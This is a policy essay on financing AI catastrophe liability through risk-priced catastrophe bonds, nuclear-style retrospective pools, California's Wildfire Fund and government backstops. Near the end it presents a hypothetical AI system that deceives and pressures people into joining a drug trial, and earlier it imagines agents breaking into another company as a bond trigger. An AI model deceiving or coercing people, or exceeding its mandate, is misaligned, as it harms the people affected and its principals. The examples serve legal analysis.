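In a January 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Daniel Reti and the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a catastrophe bond sponsored by frontier AI developers. Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge that depends on its score in a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would work like a credit rating for safety. Independent assessors would examine each developer's safety practices and controls, and developers with better scores would pay less.

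Nobody has built this index, but Reti and Weil think the parts are emerging. They mention tests for dangerous abilities by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and auditing work by a new institute called AVERI. An industry consortium or standards body could combine the results. (Reti has a commercial interest in measuring AI risk, since he runs Exona Lab, a start-up that does so, according to AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*.)

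AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the principal a year. It multiplies this by four to six because the risk is so poorly understood, then adds the original 2 percent, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. The 2 percent is AI Frontiers' own estimate and doesn't come from a loss model.

The coupon would be five to seven times the expected loss, measured the same way as Beazley's. This looks low for a first AI bond, because investors would be charging about as much as they now do for cyber risk, which they have had several years to get used to. At the 10.71 multiple of Beazley's 2024 bonds, an AI bond with a 2 percent expected loss would pay more than 21 percent a year.

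The proposal then calculates how much cover developers could buy with what they might pay. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would buy $500 million of cover at a 10 percent coupon or about $350 million at 14 percent. At 21 percent, it would buy only about $230 million.

Even $500 million is less than the $1 billion of property damage that counts as a catastrophe in California's SB 53 and the ARCH Act. If a $500 million bond used $1 billion of damage as its trigger, the smallest qualifying disaster would exhaust it and leave at least half of the damage unpaid. In the $200 billion example, the bond would cover 0.25% of the loss. Insurers use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller losses than people in AI policy do, which explains part of the confusion. Trout and colleagues put the insurers' threshold at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars.

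AI Frontiers calls its estimate a minimum and thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required coverage, more developers took part and investors gained confidence. That would cover the losses from a serious cyberattack but fall far short of the losses that would leave a large developer judgment-proof.

### Letting each developer write its own trigger

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a similar security, but for harm from today's systems, such as when a model confidently gives false information where accuracy matters or follows the letter of its instructions in a harmful way. Each developer would define the bad outcome its bond covers. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management and the credibility of the trigger, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

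The paper supports the idea with a small model of the bond's price. An investor has one unit of money to put into either a safe asset or an AI bond. The safe asset returns r, where an r of 1.04 means a 4 percent gain. The bond returns R unless the trigger occurs, which has probability p, in which case the investor loses everything.

The investor dislikes risk. Having an amount w is worth 1 − e^(−aw) to the investor, where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. Having nothing is worth zero, so the bond is worth (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) on average, and the safe asset is worth 1 − e^(−ar). In a competitive market the two must be equal, since investors would otherwise all move to the better one. Solving for R gives:

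R = −(1/a) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−ar))/(1 − p)]

With a = 1 and r = 1.04, the bond has to return about 1.078 if p is 2 percent and about 1.141 if p is 5 percent. A risk-neutral investor would accept about 1.061 and 1.095, respectively.

The formula works only if p is below e^(−ar), which is about 35 percent here. If the trigger is more likely than that, no return is high enough to attract the investor, because utility in this model never exceeds 1, however large the investor's wealth.

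The probability p depends on what investors believe about the AI system. In the model, the system's impact follows a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and spread s, where negative values are harmful. The trigger occurs if the impact is at or below a threshold τ.

They prove two propositions about the price. A higher μ lowers the return that investors demand, so a developer whose system does more good on average can borrow more cheaply. When τ is below μ, as it normally is, a larger s raises the required return because more uncertainty makes very bad outcomes more likely. They conclude that a developer can also lower its costs by disclosing more about its system, which reduces investors' uncertainty.

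The table below applies the model to four cases, again with a = 1 and r = 1.04. The units of impact are arbitrary.

| Case | Mean μ | Spread s | Threshold τ | Chance of trigger | Required return R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.074 |
| Better average impact | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.7% | 1.052 |
| More uncertainty | 0 | 1.5 | −4 | 6.5% | 1.176 |
| Trigger that is harder to meet | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.045 |

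The last row shows a problem with letting developers write their own triggers. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher return if a trigger is too lenient, narrow or vague. That is plausible for a vague trigger, since nobody can tell when it will pay. But investors should accept a lower return for a narrow one, because they are less likely to lose their money. In the model, a developer can cut its coupon by moving the threshold from −4 to −6, but the bond then pays victims only about a seventh as often. Victims aren't part of the negotiation, so somebody else has to set a minimum standard for the trigger, either in law or in the rules for auditors.

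Disclosure is also less reliable than the second proposition suggests. A developer that publishes its test results reduces uncertainty, but investors may conclude from them that the system is more dangerous than they thought. The developer would save money by publishing good results and withholding bad ones, unless the auditors could insist on seeing everything.

### Whether the developer becomes more careful

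When a catastrophe bond pays out, the money comes from the investors rather than the developer. The resulting moral hazard is worst for disasters the developer could have covered with its own money.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $30 billion of harm, and a precaution would halve that chance. Without a bond, the precaution saves the developer $150 million a year in expected damages. If a bond pays the first $20 billion of that harm, the developer loses $10 billion, so the precaution saves it only $50 million a year.

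The contract can avoid this by making the bond pay only for harm above a certain amount, as Beazley's does. If the developer had to pay the first $50 billion, a $30 billion disaster would cost it as much with the bond as without. But victims of larger disasters would have to wait until someone established that losses exceeded $50 billion.

A coupon that changes with the developer's safety can prevent moral hazard and also give the developer a stronger incentive to reduce risk than pledging its own assets would. If investors charge five times the expected loss, a developer with a 1 percent yearly chance of triggering a $20 billion bond pays $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would save it $500 million a year. If the developer had instead pledged $20 billion of its own assets that claimants could not otherwise reach, halving the risk would reduce its expected losses by only $100 million a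 year. The bond produces the larger saving because investors charge more than the expected loss.

This could change the decision in the earlier example, where halving a 1 percent yearly risk cost the developer $1 billion a year but saved it only $250 million. If the developer had a $30 billion bond whose coupon fell in full proportion to the risk, it would save another $750 million a year, and the precaution would break even.

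The calculation works only if the index reflects the fall in risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Assessors would have the same trouble as insurers turning their observations into a probability. They would probably have to assign points to each practice and choose, somewhat arbitrarily, how much each point is worth. Developers would then work on whatever earned the most points for the least money.

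*AI Risk Bonds* reasonably claims that the bonds would reward caution, but this doesn't follow from its two propositions. Its model shows how investors' beliefs affect the price, but leaves out the developer's decision about how much to spend on safety and what that spending achieves. A developer won't try to earn a lower coupon if the necessary safety measures cost more than the lower coupon would save.

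If the bonds start at the size AI Frontiers expects, most safety measures would cost a developer more than they save in coupon payments. A developer with $100 million of cover would pay $10 million a year at the lowest coupon and $14 million at the highest. Improving its score would therefore save it at most $4 million a year, which is about what Anthropic took in every half hour in the third quarter of 2026.

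As with convertible debt, a developer that has sold a bond with a fixed coupon can release a more dangerous model without paying investors more. The floating surcharge would fix this if the assessors review each new model promptly.

There is some precedent for rewarding prevention through a catastrophe bond. In 2025, North Carolina issued a $600 million bond designed to reward homeowners who install wind-resistant roofs, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* (2026). But an inspector can check a roof, and engineers know roughly how much damage a stronger one prevents.

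### What the price would say about the danger

AI Frontiers argues that if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk of catastrophe may be higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

A bond's price alone doesn't show how likely investors think the trigger is, because they also care about other things. In the model above, suppose an AI bond has to return about 1.145, which is 10.5 points more than the safe asset. Investors might think the trigger has a 5.2 percent chance of occurring and have a risk aversion of 1, or they might equally put the chance at 2 percent and have a risk aversion of about 2.4.

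Prices also depend on how much money investors want to put into the bonds. Bloomberg reports that catastrophe bonds paid about 11 percent more than US government debt in early 2023 and about 6.5 percent more in early 2026, because many new investors had entered the market. This premium fell by about 40 percent without a matching fall in the likelihood of hurricanes. The price of cyber risk relative to expected loss fell by a similar proportion between Beazley's 2024 bonds and its latest one, even though the average expected loss rose from 1.15 to 1.39 percent.

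Investors would demand an additional return on an AI bond because, unlike an ordinary catastrophe bond, it would probably lose money just when AI shares crashed. AI Frontiers accepts that this might reduce demand but suggests that investors could hedge by also betting against technology shares.

The hedge could be expensive. If AI shares fell 60 percent in a catastrophe, an investor with $100 million of bonds would have to bet against $167 million of shares to make up the loss. If no catastrophe occurred and the shares rose 20 percent, the investor would lose $33 million on the bet, more than twice the yearly coupon on the bonds. Investors who hedged with options instead would know the cost in advance, but they would still want the coupon to cover it.

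Investors' beliefs about AI are hard to infer from prices. Economists at MIT found that yields on long-term US government debt fell around AI announcements, typically by more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for weeks. According to The Asset, theory predicts that yields would rise if investors were becoming more optimistic about growth. Investors may instead have lowered their expectations for consumption growth. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) suggests that investors expect AI to increase inequality, which would hold back spending. The price of an AI catastrophe bond would be easier to interpret because the bond has a defined trigger, but some ambiguity would remain.

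A failed sale might not be good evidence of how large the risk is either. In Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), Brad Adderley of the law firm Appleby said he worked on four or five "casualty sidecars" in a year, but only two reached the market. In these deals, investors take a share of an insurer's liability business. He blamed the time and difficulty involved and uncertainty about the largest losses. An AI bond could fail for the same reasons even if the true risk was low.

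Comparing bond prices across developers would be more useful than looking at any single price. Suppose two developers sell bonds of the same size, trigger and term on the same day, and one has to pay 10 percent while the other has to pay 14 percent. The supply of capital and the link with AI shares affect both bonds in much the same way, so the difference suggests that investors think the second developer is more dangerous or know less about it. Either would be a reason for a regulator to examine the second developer more closely.

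This works only if the investors set the coupons. If a formula based on the safety index sets them, the difference reflects only the assessors' opinion. Investors who disagreed could still trade the bonds above or below face value, but those prices would be informative only if there were enough trading.

Even an ideal price would measure only the chance that the trigger is met. An investor who owns $100 of a bond loses $100 whether the disaster does $2 billion or $2 trillion of damage. So a bond that costs its issuer little doesn't show that the largest disasters are unlikely, let alone survivable.

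### Cost, secrecy and the supply of capital

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues included catastrophe bonds among the possible ways to cover AI catastrophes but were doubtful about relying on them. Weil is listed as an author of both the AI Frontiers proposal and this work, but not every author endorses all of this work's claims.

One of their objections to catastrophe bonds is that collateral is expensive. An insurer can promise far more cover in total than it has money to pay, but a catastrophe bond needs a dollar set aside for every dollar of cover. Trout and colleagues think this expense explains why such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market.

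That percentage understates how useful the bonds are for extreme losses, because the market as a whole includes many everyday claims. Araullo's *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens* reports that Beazley has $670 million of cyber bonds in place and more than $1 billion of protection against very large cyber losses. Bonds can therefore be a substantial part of the cover for a company that wants protection only against disasters.

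Papyshev and colleagues also defend full collateral. They accept that a bond can't spread risk over many policyholders as insurance does, but this spreading doesn't work well for rare disasters. In return, victims don't have to worry about whether an insurer will survive. A developer's own trust would offer the same certainty, so a bond's main advantage over self-insurance is that the money comes from outside investors.

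Outside money is limited. Fermat, a hedge fund that specialises in catastrophe bonds, expected the market to reach $70 billion in 2026, so a single $20 billion AI bond would make up more than a quarter of it. Investors had put $136 billion into catastrophe bonds and related securities by 2025, according to the broker Aon, cited in The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model*. Most of that money already covers other disasters. Larger funds could also invest, but they would need a reason to choose a risk that nobody can model.

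Trout and colleagues also object that developers know much more about their systems than investors do. Suppose one developer has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of triggering its $20 billion bond and another has a 1 percent chance, and investors can't tell them apart. If investors charge five times the average expected loss, each developer pays $550 million a year. The safer developer's expected payout is only $20 million a year, so it will probably drop out. If it does, investors will realise that only the riskier developer is left and charge it $1 billion a year.

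AI Frontiers had already answered this by arguing that developers would have to publish measures of their risk and submit to outside audits in order to sell bonds. It regards these requirements as a benefit in themselves. They could distinguish developers with plainly different practices. But a developer can't safely publish the details of a weakness its staff have found, and auditors might not find weaknesses it hides. As Papyshev and colleagues acknowledge, auditors can certify how well a developer manages risk but can't predict how its system will fail.

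Trout and colleagues' main conclusion is that catastrophe bonds can't replace audits and standards if investors won't buy the bonds without them. The AI Frontiers proposal is broadly consistent with this, since its index would consist largely of audit results. The remaining disagreement is about whether investors would add enough money or information to justify the expense.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers six ways to deal with a failure at one AI company that causes losses at many of its customers. It ranks catastrophe bonds fifth by how soon they are likely to appear, ahead of only a government backstop, because they lack an accepted trigger. An outage or the withdrawal of a faulty model is easy to observe, but it may have little connection with customers' losses.

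The catastrophe bonds for AI described in news reports would pay for damage to the machines in data centres, not for damage done by the AI running on them, so they don't show that a market for the second kind of risk has started. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds to cover AI data centre* explains that in April 2026 insurers were considering bonds of up to $1 billion for data centres, mainly to cover earthquakes and hurricanes. Investors can price those disasters with the models they already use. Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk* reports that an executive at Aon expected the first such bond within a year.

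AI Frontiers suggests starting with small, custom-made bonds and expanding once people trust the index and the triggers. In April 2024 the reinsurer Hannover Re obtained $13.75 million of one-year cover through a cyber bond of this kind, which pays according to how long a major American cloud provider's regions are out of service (Geneva Association, 2026). A similar AI bond could pay if outside investigators confirmed that a developer's agents had broken into another company and shut down its systems for more than a day. Such events are more common than catastrophes, so investors and developers could find out within a few years whether the trigger worked and how much the cover cost. But a bond this small would pay far too little to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

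## Sharing the loss among developers and with the state

Investors may never put enough money into catastrophe bonds to cover an AI disaster. Developers could instead promise to help pay for one another's disasters. For example, five developers could agree that if one of them causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, each of the others will pay up to $20 billion. Such a payment, which members of a pool owe only after one of them causes a loss, is called a retrospective premium.

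In a year without a disaster, the members pay nothing. If each of the five put $20 billion in a trust instead, together they would give up $8 billion a year in returns, assuming the eight-point gap used earlier. The promise costs less because the members don't set the money aside, but that also means victims can't be sure of getting it.

### How American nuclear plants insure one another

The owners of American nuclear power plants have had a pool like this since August 1977, when the master policy printed in the Code of Federal Regulations took effect. The pool operates under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress passed the act because it wanted to assure the public of compensation after an accident, and because private companies were reluctant to build plants while they faced potentially enormous claims, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021),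 a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants.

The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount for one accident | Paid so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500 million | About $71 million for Three Mile Island, less for dozens of smaller incidents |
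| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in total | Nothing |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | The same owners | $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in total | Nothing |
| Relief above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount | Nothing |

The site insurance is cheap. A plant pays an average of about $1.5 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.3 percent of the cover, while the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds assumed 10 to 14 percent. The insurance also paid out quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, and some later returned what they hadn't spent, but the last lawsuits didn't end until 2003.

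Nobody has tested the retrospective premiums, because no accident has cost more than the site insurance. They would take years to collect, because an owner can't owe more than about $24.7 million per reactor in one year. The whole pool would therefore raise at most $2.3 billion a year and would need until the seventh year to collect everything. The annual limit protects owners from a sudden bill but makes victims wait. If four AI developers paid their $20 billion each on the same schedule, victims would get about $12.5 billion in the first year.

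The owners owe nothing above $16.3 billion, and the law doesn't specify where further money would come from. The Congressional Research Service compares this limit with the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, where three reactors released radiation and damages have exceeded $90 billion. The owners' liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion, because they would pay separately for each of the three reactors. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining $42 billion or more.

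The pool has also been losing members. In an earlier edition, the Congressional Research Service (2018) counted 102 reactors, with operators owing up to $121.3 million for each. The maximum per reactor has since risen by 30 percent, mostly to keep up with inflation, but the pool's total has risen by only 21 percent.

Even a full pool pays only if a plant owner is liable. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences. In other cases, courts disagree about whether an owner that followed federal safety rules can still be liable under state law, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the question in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). AI developers would avoid this dispute under the panel proposed earlier, because it would decide only whether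 a model caused the harm.

### How the plants watch each other

The nuclear industry also has a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). The NRC requires $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged plant, and only NEIL sells it. Because NEIL's members share its losses, a badly run plant can cost every member money.

NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and passes on best practices. INPO normally keeps its criticism private. When one company ignored its warnings, though, INPO sent its criticism to the company's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs, according to Trout. He cites commentators who found INPO very effective. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how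 much of the improvement in safety came from INPO.

NEIL is a better precedent for inspecting AI developers than for compensating their victims, because it pays for damage to its members' own plants. American Nuclear Insurers provides the site insurance that covers harm to the public, and it also administers the retrospective premiums. INPO's influence depends on government, because a plant needs NEIL's insurance to satisfy the NRC, and NEIL insures only INPO members. A developer that disliked an AI mutual's inspectors could leave unless a law or an important customer required it to belong.

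### Two ways to pool AI losses

In October 2025 Friedman proposed that American law make frontier developers share the damages that one of them can't pay. He calls this shared residual liability. He bases it on state guaranty associations, which pay a failed insurer's customers and charge the cost to the other insurers in the state.

In the $200 billion example, the developer that caused the disaster would pay its $50 billion and its rivals would owe the remaining $150 billion. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is. If a formula assigned four rivals 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of that $150 billion, they would owe $60 billion, $45 billion, $30 billion and $15 billion.

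The pool gives a developer's rivals a reason to make it more careful, but gives the developer itself no new reason, since it would lose everything it has with or without the pool. In the earlier example, a developer with $50 billion could halve a 1 percent yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by spending $1 billion a year, but this would reduce its own expected losses by only $250 million a year. If its rivals had to pay the other $450 billion, the precaution would reduce their expected losses by $2.25 billion a year, so they would gain by paying for it or by making the developer take it.

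Few companies would survive a bill that large, so a pool needs to limit what each member owes, which weakens the incentive to take precautions. If each of the four rivals owed at most $20 billion, the precaution would save them a combined $400 million a year. With the developer's own saving of $250 million, the total would be $650 million, which is less than the precaution costs. For the precaution to break even, the limit would have to be $37.5 billion per rival.

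The rival developers also need a way to act together. If a $1 billion precaution saves each of them $563 million, none will pay for it alone. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, share tools for controlling AI systems and perhaps set up a mutual insurer.

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed such a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer modelled on NEIL. It would pay for shared safety research and be independent enough to criticise any of its members. Trout and colleagues want it to work with ordinary insurers, as NEIL does, but don't expect those insurers to supply most of the money. They suggest combining the mutual with residual liability, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop, and leave the details to later work.

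Unlike Friedman's pool, a mutual can collect premiums in advance. But its fund, like a new captive's, would take many years to build up, and until then it would have to rely on retrospective premiums. A mutual with five owners may also be less independent than NEIL, because if the owners had equal votes, any three careless ones could choose lenient inspectors. Giving outside directors a veto over the inspection rules would reduce that risk.

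### Why AI developers are harder to pool than reactors

Five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the $15 billion that the nuclear pool gets from $158 million per reactor. To raise $100 billion, they would have to pay $20 billion each, and if the developer that caused the disaster was bankrupt, the pool would have only $80 billion. The small membership does make monitoring easier. A developer that owes a quarter of the bill has a much stronger reason to check on the others than a reactor owner, who bears about 1 percent of the pool's cost for each reactor it owns and can hope that someone else will do the checking.

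The pool also has to define what counts as a member. Nuclear law treats several small reactors at one plant as a single reactor if they meet certain size limits. Six reactors of 120 megawatts each therefore owe at most $165.9 million together, including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million. AI developers would look for similar savings, for example by splitting their work among subsidiaries that are each too small to join. Charging each corporate group based on its total size would prevent that.

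#### When every member is in trouble at once

Pooling works best when one member's losses have little effect on the others. But a flaw that frontier models share could cause losses for several members at once. Even if only one developer caused a disaster, customers might stop trusting the other members, and a government might order their models offline. Those members would then owe up to $20 billion each while losing revenue.

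Similarly, after Fukushima, the Japanese government made the other nuclear companies contribute to compensation while they were losing the income from their own plants. All the country's reactors were offline by May 2012.

Trout and colleagues see this shared exposure as an advantage. An AI disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island would damage every frontier developer's reputation, so each already has a reason to want the others to be careful. That is a good reason to expect members to inspect one another, but the shared damage also makes their promises to pay less reliable. The pool could ask each member to back part of its promise with government securities or a letter of credit, at the cost described earlier. If every member backed half, the pool would still have $40 billion when the four surviving members couldn't pay anything more.

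#### Careful developers paying for careless ones

Suppose one developer has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster and four others each have a 1 percent chance. If each member of a pool owes $20 billion when another member causes a disaster, the careful developer expects to pay about $800 million a year for the others' disasters. The other four together expect to pay only $80 million a year for the careful developer's, so it would be foolish for that developer to join voluntarily.

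Friedman proposes basing each member's share on its risk. If the four paying members divided $80 billion in proportion to their risk, the careful developer would owe about $2.6 billion after a rival's disaster. Its expected cost would fall to about $103 million a year, close to what the other members expect to pay on its behalf. But a tenfold difference in risk is hard to measure. Friedman's formula mostly measures size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. The shares should also depend on inspection results.

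A pool that pays too early can also make a careless developer more careless. Friedman's simplest solution is for the other developers to pay nothing until the one that caused the disaster has run out of money. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous company buy what was left of it. He therefore considers letting the pool pay sooner, as a loan that the developer must repay. Every failing developer would claim to be close to a breakthrough, so a sceptical judge would have to decide which ones qualify. A loan is still much better than a gift, because a developer that survives eventually bears the cost itself.

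He also argues that any remaining moral hazard could be useful, since members who expect a rival to become reckless will watch it more closely. This works only if they can see what the rival is doing and stop it.

#### Rivals sharing information

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but suggests that Congress write an explicit exemption to remove the doubt. The exemption should be narrow, because developers that can agree on safety standards might also agree on prices, or set standards that only the largest companies can afford to meet.

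Trade secrets may be a bigger obstacle. Friedman points out in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that many of the largest American law firms own mutual insurers together despite competing for clients. But a law firm can show an insurer how it checks for conflicts of interest without helping a rival much. Inspectors at a frontier developer might need to see how it trained a model, which could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The mutual should employ its own inspectors and give members only a rating and a list of problems. Members would then know less about one another but would be more willing to let the inspectors in.

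#### Leaving before the bill arrives

A member of a retrospective pool can be protected for years and then try to avoid paying. To reduce this risk, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* requires each nuclear reactor owner to show every year that it could pay its retrospective premium. The owner can use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a credit line, government securities in escrow, or a financial statement showing that it could raise the cash within three months.

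If an owner doesn't pay, the NRC may pay on its behalf and take a lien on all the owner's property. If the NRC tells the owner that it can afford to repay and the owner hasn't done so within 120 days, the NRC will move to suspend the owner's licence for 30 days and may later terminate it. Closing a reactor doesn't always end its membership of the pool, since one of the 95 reactors in the pool is no longer operating.

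AI developers have no comparable licence to lose, so their contract would need to do more to hold them to their commitments. It could require two years' notice before a member leaves and keep that member responsible for any disaster during the notice period, even if the bill comes after it has left. It should also base each member's share on its size before the disaster, or members would have a reason to move assets elsewhere as soon as they heard about one. Financial statements are the weakest of the nuclear guarantees for this purpose, because AI developers that look healthy before a disaster could fail together, as the self-bonded coal companies did.

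### What happened when California funded its pool in advance

California created its Wildfire Fund in July 2019, six months after Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) filed for bankruptcy over fires its equipment had started. The fund was to receive about $21 billion. Customers of the state's three large investor-owned electricity companies would pay half through a charge on their bills, and the companies' shareholders would pay the other half, with $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year for ten years.

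A company can draw on the fund when the claims from its fires in one year exceed $1 billion or the insurance it has to carry, whichever is greater. State regulators later decide whether the company acted prudently. If it didn't, it must repay the fund, but if it has a valid safety certificate, its repayments over three years are generally capped at 20 percent of the equity in its transmission and distribution business. The cap does not apply if the company consciously disregarded safety.

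The Eaton fire began near Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Southern California Edison's power lines were suspected of starting it, and state officials warned that claims from the fire could exhaust the fund. Edison had a valid safety certificate, so it could draw on the fund and would have to repay at most about $4 billion, unless regulators found conscious disregard.

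Edison's shareholders were responsible for 31.5 percent of the shareholders' half, or about $3.3 billion. If the fire had used up the whole $21 billion and Edison had to repay $4 billion, its shareholders would have paid about $7 billion. Customers and the other two companies would have paid the rest. PG&E's shareholders, who provided 64.2 percent of the shareholders' half, would have had no fund left for PG&E's next fire.

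In September 2025 California agreed to add $18 billion for later fires, again divided equally between customers and shareholders. The new shareholder money includes $300 million a year from 2029 to 2045, plus up to $3.9 billion that the companies will owe only if the fund needs it. The $3.9 billion is a retrospective premium, added to a fund that had relied on money paid in advance.

An AI pool could from the start combine money paid in advance, which would let victims receive something quickly, with retrospective premiums, which would refill the fund before a second disaster. But California could raise another $9 billion by charging electricity customers, most of whom can't easily switch suppliers. AI developers' customers can leave, so the developers would have to pay more of the cost themselves. Edison's certificate also shows a limitation of making access to an AI fund depend on passing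 a safety review, since a certificate may show that a company has an acceptable plan without guaranteeing that its equipment is safe.

### When the state should cover the largest losses

No pool of five developers could pay for a $2 trillion disaster. A public backstop is a government promise to pay some of the losses above what private companies cover. It can make private insurance possible by limiting how much insurers could lose, as Trout and colleagues think the Price-Anderson Act did for nuclear power.

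American terrorism insurance is another example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. According to Trout and colleagues, this grounded airlines and halted large building projects, whose loans required insurance they could no longer buy. In November 2002 Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer terrorism cover and the government pays part of the losses.

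Under the terms that Congress renewed in 2019, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. The programme stops once losses reach $100 billion in a year. Suppose an insurer that collected $1 billion in premiums the previous year faces $2 billion in claims. It pays the first $200 million and 20 percent of the remaining $1.8 billion, for a total of $560 million, and the government pays the other $1.44 billion.

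Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the programme has created moral hazard. They also call it a straight subsidy, which slightly overstates the case because the government can recover some of its money afterwards through a surcharge on insurance premiums, and must do so after smaller attacks. After the largest attacks, recovery is optional, so taxpayers may bear the whole cost.

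Moral hazard is also a greater concern in an AI programme than in a terrorism programme. The owner of an office tower can do little to stop a terrorist attack, while a frontier developer chooses how to train, test and release its models. An AI backstop should therefore be closer to the nuclear system, in which the industry owes more than $16 billion before Congress has to consider paying anything.

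#### Who gains from a limit on liability

Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy too, because it caps what plant owners can lose. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits a company's liability, and that a cap well above what the company could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. Whether he is right depends on how much the company is worth. If a developer has $50 billion, a $100 billion cap doesn't reduce what victims can collect from it. But the same cap would be a large subsidy to a company as valuable as Anthropic. A government backstop can pay victims without capping the developer's liability, if the government keeps the right to recover its money from the developer.

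Trout and colleagues also note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. This is weak evidence that the system isn't a subsidy, because an insurer that charges too little for covering a rare disaster also makes a profit until the disaster happens. If a government promised to cover $400 billion of AI losses, and the yearly chance of having to pay it all was 0.1 percent, it would need to collect $400 million a year to break even on average. If it collected only half that, it would still have about a 95 percent chance of going 50 years without a payout and showing a profit.

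Without an explicit backstop, developers would probably still have an implicit one. Trout and colleagues argue that a government can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so developers already benefit from an unwritten promise they don't pay for. If that is right, writing the promise down would let the government ask for something in return.

#### What the state could ask for

Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, more transparency, and payments from developers that could fund programmes to manage disruption from AI. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. No private inspector could produce these scores.

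Another possible condition, based on Price-Anderson, is that developers give up most of their legal defences after a catastrophe and so accept something close to strict liability. Trout also wants AI liability to be exclusive, so that victims would claim only against the developer and not, say, the hospital that used its model. This would make it clearer whose insurance has to pay, but would also protect a hospital that had ignored a security warning. The law could let the developer recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

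The government can also punish carelessness without withholding compensation. It pays up to $16.6 billion for nuclear accidents at Energy Department sites, even when a private contractor runs the site. But the department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges for knowingly and wilfully breaking them.

An AI backstop should keep paying even if a developer breaks the conditions of its cover, since cancelling the cover would mainly hurt the victims. The government could pay them first and then take a lien on the developer's property, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can when a nuclear plant owner doesn't pay its share.

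## Charging in advance for harms no fund could cover

A government can't pay for a disaster that destroys it, and people killed in the disaster can't collect. Weil calls a harm practically uncompensable if nobody could sue for it or collect the damages. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he includes human extinction, disasters that stop the courts from working, and disasters that cost more than a developer and its insurers could pay. The last kind can fall far short of extinction. At the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss.

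Once the harm exceeds what a developer can pay, the threat of greater liability afterwards deters it no further. As in Shavell's model, a developer that would lose everything in a $1 trillion disaster has nothing more to lose in a $100 trillion one. Two proposals would therefore collect the money earlier. Weil would charge a developer when a smaller accident reveals that it risked a catastrophe. Trout would charge it a fee for the risk whether or not anything goes wrong.

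### Paying for the disaster that nearly happened

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using them to make developers pay for the risk of uncompensable harm before that harm occurs, since afterward there may be no one left to pay.

His main example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The harm is limited, but the developer couldn't have been confident before releasing the system that it would misbehave only in this way.

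Suppose 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. Experts conclude that releasing the system also created a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion loss. The expected value of that loss is $100 million, so each patient would receive $1 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

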